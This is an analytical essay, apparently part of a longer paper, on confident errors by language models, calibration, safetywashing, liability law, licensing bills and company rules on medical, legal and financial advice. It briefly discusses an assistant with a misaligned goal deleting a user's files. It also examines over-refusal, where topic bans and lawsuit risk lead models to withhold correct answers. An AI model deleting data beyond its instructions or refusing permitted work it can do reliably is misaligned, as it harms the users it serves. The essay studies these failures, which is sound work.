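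"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives the example of a program that makes a wrong diagnosis with so much confidence that nobody flags the case for human review. The paper argues that a system in unfamiliar conditions should often perform well and should also detect when it is performing badly. It describes accidents as harmful and "unexpected" results, but that word fits less well a decade later. Developers can't be very surprised when a model invents a court case, even if the lawyer who cites it may be.

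Sorting accidents by stages of technical design can also leave out the people who use the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases to see what such frameworks miss. The case of the man with bromism would be a good addition, since the reply he probably got was true.

The American standards agency NIST lists "confabulation" among twelve risks in its 2024 profile of generative AI, alongside weapons information and breaches of privacy. The term covers false content that a system presents confidently and that may mislead people, which is almost the same as a confident error. It doesn't cover the bromide reply either.

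Shah and colleagues' category of mistakes depends on what the system knew, while OpenAI's 2025 category of execution errors depends on whether the model understood the task. If the model understood the task but gave the wrong medication dose, OpenAI classed that as an execution error. Its suggested remedies included expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to decide for themselves. If the model misunderstood, OpenAI classed the result under misaligned goals, as when a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. That is also a competence gap, at least if the model couldn't reliably work out what people mean by such requests. The 2025 list therefore split competence gaps between two headings.

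The October 2026 version lists different categories: manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Wrong doses and misaligned goals now both count as failures originating with the model. Mowshowitz accepts that harmful instructions from a third party differ from a user's, but he wants to keep misaligned goals separate from execution errors. He suggests making four categories by splitting either the failures originating with the model or the harmful instructions.

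He is probably right, because greater ability tends to reduce execution errors but would make a model with a bad goal more dangerous. A company that reports a single figure for "failures originating with the model" could halve it by fixing wrong doses while the problem of bad goals got worse. The old boundary was untidy, as the deleted files show, but it was better than having none. Both versions count wrong doses as a risk.

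This agreement deserves only limited weight, because people write such lists for different purposes and can easily add another item. Shah and colleagues, for example, name mistakes as an area of risk but leave them out of their paper's scope.

### Will better models fix it?

Competence gaps are a danger to people who use current models, even if next year's models may close them. There is a lot of truth in the objection that these gaps are a product-quality problem that better models will fix. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, wrong answers fell from 49% for GPT-5 to 37% for GPT-5.5.

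People also change their behaviour as models improve. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *k* the share of wrong answers that users catch by checking. The errors that get through are

$$e\,(1-k).$$

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its wary users catch 90% of the errors, so 1% of all answers are uncaught errors. A later model is wrong only 2% of the time, but its users have relaxed and catch 40% of the errors. Uncaught errors then make up 1.2% of all answers, although the model is wrong a fifth as often. These numbers are invented, and the effect could easily be smaller. Better models also attract more users with more serious questions, including questions at the new limit of the models' competence.

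Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, doubt that greater size alone will make failures orderly. They asked whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To measure this, they split a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

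$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{error from variance}}{\text{error from bias}+\text{error from variance}}.$$

If the right dose is 5 millilitres, a model that gives 15 every time has an incoherence of zero, while a model whose doses scatter evenly around 5 has an incoherence of 1. In all the tasks and leading models tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment.

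If that pattern holds, bad outcomes from capable models may often look more like industrial accidents than plots, and methods for preventing accidents become more important. But the evidence has limits, because incoherence is variance's share of the error and can rise while the total error shrinks. If bias falls from 30 units to 2 and variance from 10 to 6, incoherence rises from 25% to 75%, even though total error falls from 40 units to 8. A model can also make a consistent error without pursuing a goal, such as always recommending walking to the car wash when the car needs to be there.

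### Safetywashing

If wrong answers count as a safety problem, a company that trains a bigger model can report its higher accuracy as safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety, and they measured how easily this could happen. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on standard ability tests into a single score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test followed their ranking on ability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For the two calibration measures, they used accuracy instead of the combined ability score.

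| Safety test or measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Calibration, by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Calibration, by RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" (2024) found that scores on roughly half of the safety tests it examined were closely correlated with models' general ability. A developer could therefore raise a model's TruthfulQA score by spending more on training, and then present the higher score as progress on truthfulness.

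The two calibration measures gave opposite results, and the reason is instructive. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a model that gives every answer the same confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, it comes to

$$\underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{p\,(1-p)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

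The Brier score can favor an overconfident model over a well-calibrated one if the overconfident model is more accurate. The version for a single answer adds a calibration term to a refinement term, and lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and claims 99% confidence scores 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24. RMS calibration error drops the refinement term, so it favors the second model, which has an error of zero compared with 9 percentage points for the first. Ren and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that covers all the options in a multiple-choice question.

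This objection is the most useful one because it shows which improvements a company can fairly call safety work. Ren and colleagues ask developers to claim safety progress only where safety has improved by more than the gain in ability would produce. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its small models meet that standard, because the newer model gave far fewer wrong answers despite being slightly less accurate. The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 doesn't meet it, because GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers by answering more questions correctly. On the questions it didn't get right, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong answer rather than no answer.

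The low correlation for RMS calibration error also weakens the claim that better models will fix everything. If accuracy and calibration hardly rise together, developers will have to work on calibration separately. The models in the study date from 2024 and earlier, so the study should be repeated with newer ones, but the high calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that the problem persisted in 2025.

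Training that makes a model more accurate about children's drug doses reduces the risk of an overdose. But the same training may also make the model more useful to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, as the last row of the table suggests, so a company can't infer from fewer wrong doses that its model is safer overall.

### Catastrophic risk and limited attention

Another worry is that focusing on mistakes such as wrong doses distracts from much larger dangers. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes aside for roughly this reason. They are concerned with harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and they expect mistakes to cause it much less often than misuse or misalignment. They argue that testing and other standard safety practices work well when there is no adversary, and have already made human mistakes extremely unlikely to cause disasters on that scale. Their remedies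 for mistakes include releasing a system in stages and using separate checks to verify an action before the system takes it.

Expected death tolls can justify giving AI catastrophes priority over competence gaps. Suppose models' confident errors kill 1,000 people a year, and an AI catastrophe that would kill a billion people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The catastrophe's expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, a hundred times as high. Someone who believes numbers like these should put most of their effort into preventing the catastrophe. But competence gaps are still a safety risk even if they are a lower priority, because the errors would still kill 1,000 people a year.

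The two problems also partly overlap. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that overloads a power grid because it confidently but wrongly believes that a region is short of electricity. It fails in the same way as a chatbot that guesses a dose, and the damage is greater only because the agent controls more. Standard safety practices may also do less than Shah and colleagues hope, if *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is right that many of them depend on explicitly programmed decisions. Still, nobody has shown that such a mistake is likely to threaten humanity, and the case for taking competence gaps seriously doesn't depend on that being likely.

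In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue, by contrast, that deployed AI systems often don't work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay this too little attention. In their view, people debate how to align a system with human values without first asking whether it does anything useful. They sort real cases into types of failure and point out that familiar policies become available once the question is whether a product works.

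"Often do not work" was a fair description of many AI systems in 2022, but it is a poor one of the best language models now. It still makes sense to find out how often a medical chatbot gets the dose right before asking whether it respects a patient's autonomy. The two complaints about attention can both be correct, since one concerns research on future systems and the other concerns products already on sale. A practical response is to report the risks separately, so that accurate dosing isn't mistaken for evidence of lower risk from weapons or loss of control.

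### Leaving it to the courts

The last objection is that liability law already deals with careless products. If a chatbot's wrong answer injures someone, they can sue, and the prospect of damages will make developers careful. This sometimes works. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

Liability isn't really an alternative to treating these errors as a safety risk, because a court has to ask much the same questions. In a well-known American formula from 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

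$$B < P\,L,$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. So the court considers how serious the harm was, whether the developer could have foreseen it, and whether the developer could have reduced it at a reasonable cost. Those are the first three premises of the argument. Somebody also has to work out what a careful developer would have done, and much of that knowledge will come from research on calibration and abstention.

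Lawsuits also depend on victims who notice the harm and can prove its cause. The Air Canada customer had a screenshot, but the doctors who treated the man with bromism never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. The saver who loses almost £11,000 over 30 years to a chatbot's bad advice may never find out. If one such saver in 1,000 notices, sues and wins the full amount, the developer can expect to pay about £11 for each such error. A safeguard that cost £50 per error prevented would save savers far more than that, but the threat of lawsuits wouldn't give the developer enough reason to build it. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier by counting software as a product, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses like the saver's.

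## Whether competence refusals belong in safety policy

A written rule can apply before a model answers, while a court can deal with a confident error only after it has hurt somebody. AI companies and lawmakers already have quite a few rules about medical, legal and financial advice, but hardly any of them are about competence. Most depend on the subject of the question or on who holds a licence, even though a model may answer reliably on a subject reserved for doctors and badly on one that anybody may discuss.

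### The ban that OpenAI didn't impose

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, list what customers may not do with the company's products. One entry, listed between real-money gambling and unsolicited safety testing, forbids providing personalised advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitably licensed person takes part. Another forbids automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, law, credit and insurance unless a person reviews them.

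Many people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health and legal questions. The betting platform Kalshi announced in a since-deleted post that it would "no longer provide health or legal advice", and similar rumours spread on LinkedIn, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, replied that the terms were not new and that the model's behaviour hadn't changed, quoted in Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air, No ChatGPT Health or Legal Information Ban*.

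The older policy supports Singhal's claim about the terms. It already prohibited users from providing tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review, according to techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*. In practice, ChatGPT continued to draft contracts for anyone who asked, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports.

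The confusion is understandable because the clause governs customers, not the model. A clinic that let ChatGPT treat patients without a doctor would plainly break it, but it is less clear whether someone who asks about their own rash does. Brenda Leong, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, thinks OpenAI intends to shift as much responsibility as it can to the user. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, says that if a user sued OpenAI for malpractice, the company could even countersue for breach of its terms, though he doubts anyone knows whether the shift will hold up in court. He expects the shift to hurt mainly people who represent themselves, since they will keep using ChatGPT for legal advice anyway.

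The clause does very little by itself to protect against confident errors. It may change who is liable for a wrong dose, but it doesn't make the dose more likely to be right. It could help in organisations that read their contracts and put a professional in charge, which is roughly the arrangement that worked in the Nairobi clinics.

### Information without advice

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers the model's own behaviour, includes the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice". On subjects such as law, medicine and finance, OpenAI wants the model to inform the user without giving definitive advice that is better left to a licensed professional. The model should also say briefly that it isn't a professional, or suggest when to see one.

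In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The approved reply declines to give direct financial advice, but mentions that broad index funds serve most people better than individual shares and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. OpenAI counts a reply as a violation if it only explains that the model isn't a licensed adviser and that the answer depends on the user's goals.

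In the other example, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. The approved reply explains that this is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure. It also gives common causes, suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor. The violating reply is a single sentence: "You have orthostatic hypotension."

So this isn't really a rule about refusing, since a model that only refused would break it. Both dizziness replies name the same condition, and the short one is quite likely to be correct. Its faults are unwarranted certainty and the missing advice about when to worry, and both would matter just as much on a subject that needs no licence. Someone who sends a photograph of a wild mushroom and reads "That's a chanterelle" has the same problem, possibly a worse one. (OpenAI's general guidance on expressing doubt would cover the mushroom.)

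OpenAI ranks its instructions by who can override them, and nobody outside the company can override the top two levels, root and system. The rule on regulated advice is one level lower, so a developer building on the model can explicitly switch it off, but a user can't. A hospital could therefore have a tool that gives its doctors a plain diagnosis, while a patient using ChatGPT at home would get general information and a disclaimer.

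The October 2026 text may treat this differently. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the one from August, doesn't mention whether the rule on regulated advice was changed or kept. It describes a new principle that the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. This principle could serve some of the same purpose as the old rule, because a good pharmacist's norms include admitting when a question needs a doctor. But those norms assume that the pharmacist has passed the exams, and a model could easily copy a pharmacist's manner without having the knowledge.

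### What other companies' rules depend on

Meta's Llama Guard 3, a 2024 model that checks other models' conversations for hazards, has a category called "specialized advice". It covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, as well as replies that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. The definition makes no exception for good advice, so an operator who blocks everything in the category will block correct drug doses along with wrong ones. Operators can, however, exclude the category. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, also has a specialised-advice hazard, which covers health, law, finance and elections. It is one of twelve hazards in the benchmark, alongside others such as child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons.

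Google takes nearly the opposite approach in its guidelines for the Gemini app. Whatever the subject, Gemini should not produce factually inaccurate output that could significantly harm someone's health, safety or finances. This is the right goal, but it is hard to follow as an instruction because a model can't reliably identify which of its answers are wrong. It works better as a standard for judging answers afterwards, since it makes a wrong dose a breach of policy rather than just a poor answer.

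Anthropic puts the duty on the businesses that deploy its models. For high-risk uses such as legal, medical and financial advice to consumers, its usage policy requires them to have a qualified professional review the output first and to disclose that they use AI. OpenAI's October 2025 clause resembles revisions Anthropic announced that August, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. However, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, warns that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe and that too much caution has real downsides.

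| Rule | What it depends on | Can a correct answer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | Tailored advice that needs a licence, with no professional involved | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec | Definitive advice best left to a professional | Yes |
| Llama Guard 3 | Specialised financial, medical or legal advice | Yes |
| Google's Gemini guidelines | A factual error that could do serious harm | No |
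| Anthropic's high-risk requirements | No professional review, or no disclosure of AI | Yes |

A correct answer can break four of these five rules. Those four can still be good rules, because a professional who reviews an answer can catch errors nobody foresaw. But a developer can't learn from any of them where its model's competence ends.

### Licensing law

American states already decide who may practise medicine or law, so their legislators have tried to apply the same approach to chatbots. The most ambitious attempt is New York's Senate Bill 7263. According to PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor, threatening AI providers*, the bill would make a company that runs a chatbot liable for letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. It covers professions including medicine, dentistry,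 psychology, architecture and law.

Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* reports that anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. A notice that the chatbot isn't human would not be a defence. The bill exempts developers who only license their technology to others. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT, but if a bank built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the bank would be liable.

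The bill's sponsor presents it as a measure against impersonation. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argues that anyone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill with bad advice faces criminal liability, and that the same standard should apply to a chatbot that invents a medical licence. A committee of the state's lawyers supports the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026). (The association's members have an obvious interest in who may give legal advice, though that doesn't make them wrong.)

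The operative words cover much more than impersonation. A chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor could still give a "substantive response" about a rash. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) makes this objection and adds that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unlicensed practice begins. Courts have long had to make that guess. In 1967 a court convicted a non-lawyer over a best-selling book about estate planning, but the conviction was later overturned on free-speech grounds. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court held that LegalZoom, a website that helps customers fill in legal forms, wasn't practising law. Neither case settles much about a program that reads a person's lease and tells them whether to sue.

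The bill has one feature that tracks competence better than its wording suggests. Because victims can recover only actual damages, a correct answer about a rash should cost the company nothing even if it breaks the rule. The trouble is what a company would do to avoid the wrong ones. Take a legal question that a model gets right 98% of the time, where a right answer is worth $100 to the user and a wrong one costs $2,000. The user gains, on average,

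$$0.98\times 100-0.02\times 2{,}000=\$58.$$

The company might earn five cents from that answer. If one in every 100 people with a wrong answer sues and recovers the $2,000, its expected bill is 0.02 × 0.01 × $2,000, or 40 cents. Answering would lose the company money on average, so it refuses and the user forgoes the $58. A threat of lawsuits too weak to make a company spend £50 on a safeguard, as in the saver's case, can still lead it to refuse, because refusing costs it almost nothing.

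A New York Senate committee approved the bill 6–0 in early 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NY Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots From Providing 'Substantive' Medical or Legal* (2026). In April, the law firm Dechert called the bill's future uncertain and compared it with a similar Virginia bill that never left committee. New Hampshire's version would ban AI from providing any licensed service but would not let individuals sue. Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* concludes that New York's bill may do more to increase litigation than to curb unlicensed practice, which seems about right.

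Companies could face such claims without a new statute. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a settled claim.

The laws that states have passed are narrower. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and deployers from using terms that falsely suggest a medical licence, according to Baker Donelson. An inspector can check compliance by reading the screen. The law removes one false sign of competence, but no statute can easily ban another, a confident tone. An earlier California law, Assembly Bill 3030, requires AI-generated clinical messages to patients to carry a disclaimer and directions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has read and approved them. Illinois forbids AI therapy unless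 a licensed professional delivers the service.

### Laws that ask for evidence

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The commission complained partly that the company had never tested whether the output was as good as a lawyer's. That part of the complaint would have failed if DoNotPay had run the tests and done well, but a charge of practising law without a licence could still have succeeded.

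Utah has gone further. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for common chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors first review 250 renewals in each class of drug. If all 250 turn out to be right, the method that Dong and Shinnou used for confidence thresholds puts the true error rate, at 95% confidence, below

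$$1-0.05^{1/250}\approx 1.2\%.$$

That ceiling would be worrying for a blood thinner but comfortable for hay fever tablets, so a single figure of 250 is a bit crude. The pilot also starts with an easy task, since a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose. Still, the permission depends on the software's demonstrated competence, an approach regulators have rarely tried with language models on other questions.

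The European Union's AI Act has a similar element. Providers of "high-risk" systems must declare their accuracy in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include software that triages emergency patients and many medical devices, but the classification depends largely on the purpose the provider declares. A general chatbot therefore mostly escapes it, even if millions of people use it as a doctor. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026.)

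Ordinary confident errors also fall outside the American laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same focus. If a model gives a thousand people at home the wrong dose, each error is a separate incident, so the combined harm does not count toward the threshold.

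### Rules by topic and rules by reliability

A rule that bans certain topics is easy to audit. An auditor can read 500 conversations and mark which ones contain a diagnosis, without knowing whether any diagnosis was right. A program like Llama Guard can do much of the marking. People argue about where information ends and advice begins, but most cases are clear enough.

The rule fails because the subjects that require a licence don't match the subjects where models lack competence. In the audit by Tiller and colleagues, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, which are matters for doctors, and worst on nutrition, where anyone may offer general advice in many places. The man who ate sodium bromide may have asked only what can replace chloride, which looks like a chemistry question.

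A reliability-based rule would let the model answer wherever it has proved reliable enough for the use. This tracks competence by definition, but only as well as someone can measure it. Suppose people ask the model 1,000 questions on which a wrong answer could hurt someone. It gets 90% right on the 600 about medicine, law or finance, and 80% right on the other 400, which are about things like wild mushrooms and car brakes.

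| Rule | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Refuse medicine, law and finance | 60 | 540 | 80 |
| Withhold the 200 least confident answers, with a good score | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Withhold 200 answers, with a useless score | 28 | 172 | 112 |

The topic rule withholds nine correct answers for each error it stops, while the good confidence score withholds one. The useless score, which withholds answers at random, does better than the topic rule, at about six, because the topic rule happens to block the subjects on which this model is more accurate. If the accuracies were reversed, the topic rule would easily beat random withholding, but not the good score. If errors about medicine do ten times as much harm as errors about brakes, the topic rule prevents more harm than its error count suggests, and a sensible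 reliability rule would set a higher threshold for medicine.

The last row describes a real danger. A threshold tested on familiar questions can fail badly on new ones, and the company may not notice because the system still declines a reasonable number of questions. In the triage test, the cases OpenEvidence declined were all mild, but an auditor who counted refusals would have judged it cautious.

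Topic is still useful because a system can recognise it even when its confidence score can't be trusted, just as a car under the Waymo ban can recognise a freeway. A reasonable policy would therefore use measured reliability to decide which kinds of question to restrict, and topic to recognise those questions when they come up.

### Why competence refusals need their own rules

Safety policies already tell models to refuse some requests, mostly those for dangerous information. Refusals for incompetence, such as declining to give unreliable medical advice, should work differently in at least two ways, so policies should not simply add them to the same list.

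Safety refusals and competence refusals should change in different ways as models improve. A model that knows more about pathogens has more reason to withhold a recipe, while one that knows more about paediatrics has less reason to withhold a dose. A company that keeps both kinds of refusal on one list, and asks at each release only whether the new model is more dangerous, will tighten rules it should relax. Scores on OpenAI's HealthBench nearly doubled between GPT-4o and o3, so a refusal that made sense for GPT-4o may have been harmful in o3.

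The model should also handle a user's follow-up differently after a safety refusal than after a competence refusal. If someone asks for a nerve agent and then says it is for a school project, the model should refuse again. If it declined to answer a question about a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, and the user then types out the name on the label, it should answer at once. The model should reconsider a competence refusal when the user provides new information, but not when the user merely insists, because insisting adds no information. A classifier trained to resist persuasion may therefore be the wrong tool for competence refusals.

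This is a good reason to keep competence refusals under different rules from weapons, but not to leave them out of safety policy. If nobody in a company is responsible for deciding which answers its model shouldn't give, the decision will fall to whoever wants the product to seem helpful.

### Fixed refusals, adjustable defaults and published rates

A fixed refusal, which neither developers nor users can lift, makes sense only in the few cases where the harm would be severe and the model either does worse than the person's alternative or hasn't yet been shown to do better or worse. The case for one is strongest when the risk falls on someone other than the user. A request for a numerical dose for a small child probably qualifies if the model has no dosing guide to consult, though the reply should still list the signs of an emergency and say whom to call. California's order against Waymo is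 a decent pattern because it lasts until the company proves that its cars can cope. A fixed refusal about doses should also name the test that would end it, and the company should run that test on every new model.

For most other questions, a default works better, because the right amount of caution depends on who is asking and what help they have. OpenAI seems to agree. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules in the October 2026 Model Spec remain defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

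The weakness of defaults is that whoever changes one may not be the person who gets hurt. In the 2025 version, OpenAI justified giving developers wide latitude partly on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. That is plausible, but if customers prefer a fabricated answer to a refusal, as they did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a developer whose product is exactly as cautious as it should be will also be less competitive. A company that licenses a model could correct for this by requesting test results before a developer switches off a default on, say, drug doses. The tests should cover the sort of questions that the developer's own users ask. A hospital could produce these results. A two-person start-up might find the testing burdensome, but it shouldn't provide drug doses if it can't test them.

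Users could also have a say, perhaps most usefully by making a choice in advance. In an example from the October 2026 text, described by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order and flatly refusing as violations, and says the model should check whether this is a deliberate exception. Someone who tends to talk themselves out of seeing doctors could make a similar request about symptoms. This would only help people who know they have that tendency, which Warren Tierney apparently learned about himself too late.

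Published rates don't prevent any particular error, but without them nobody can tell where fixed refusals or defaults belong. For each field, a company would need to publish at least the share of questions its model answers, the share of those answers that are wrong and carry no warning, and the share of declined questions the model would have answered correctly. Leaving one out could mislead readers, since a low error rate may only mean that the model declines most questions.

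The work is considerable but not absurd. To measure an error rate of around 3% to within one percentage point takes about

$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.03\times 0.97}{0.01^2}\approx 1{,}100$$

answered questions in each field, or about 44,000 for 40 fields. OpenAI has already paid for work on that scale with HealthBench, so a large developer could manage the medical part. "Children's doses" would have to be a field of its own and not a fraction of "health", or the average would hide it again. SB 53 already makes large developers publish a safety framework, and although it doesn't ask for error rates, a company could put them in the same document.

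Some of the 1,100 test items should be whole conversations with real people, because short questions will still miss what goes wrong when a frightened person describes their symptoms badly. A company could also invalidate the results by training on the test items, so someone outside the company should keep them private, as Artificial Analysis does with nine tenths of AA-Omniscience, and replace them as the models improve.
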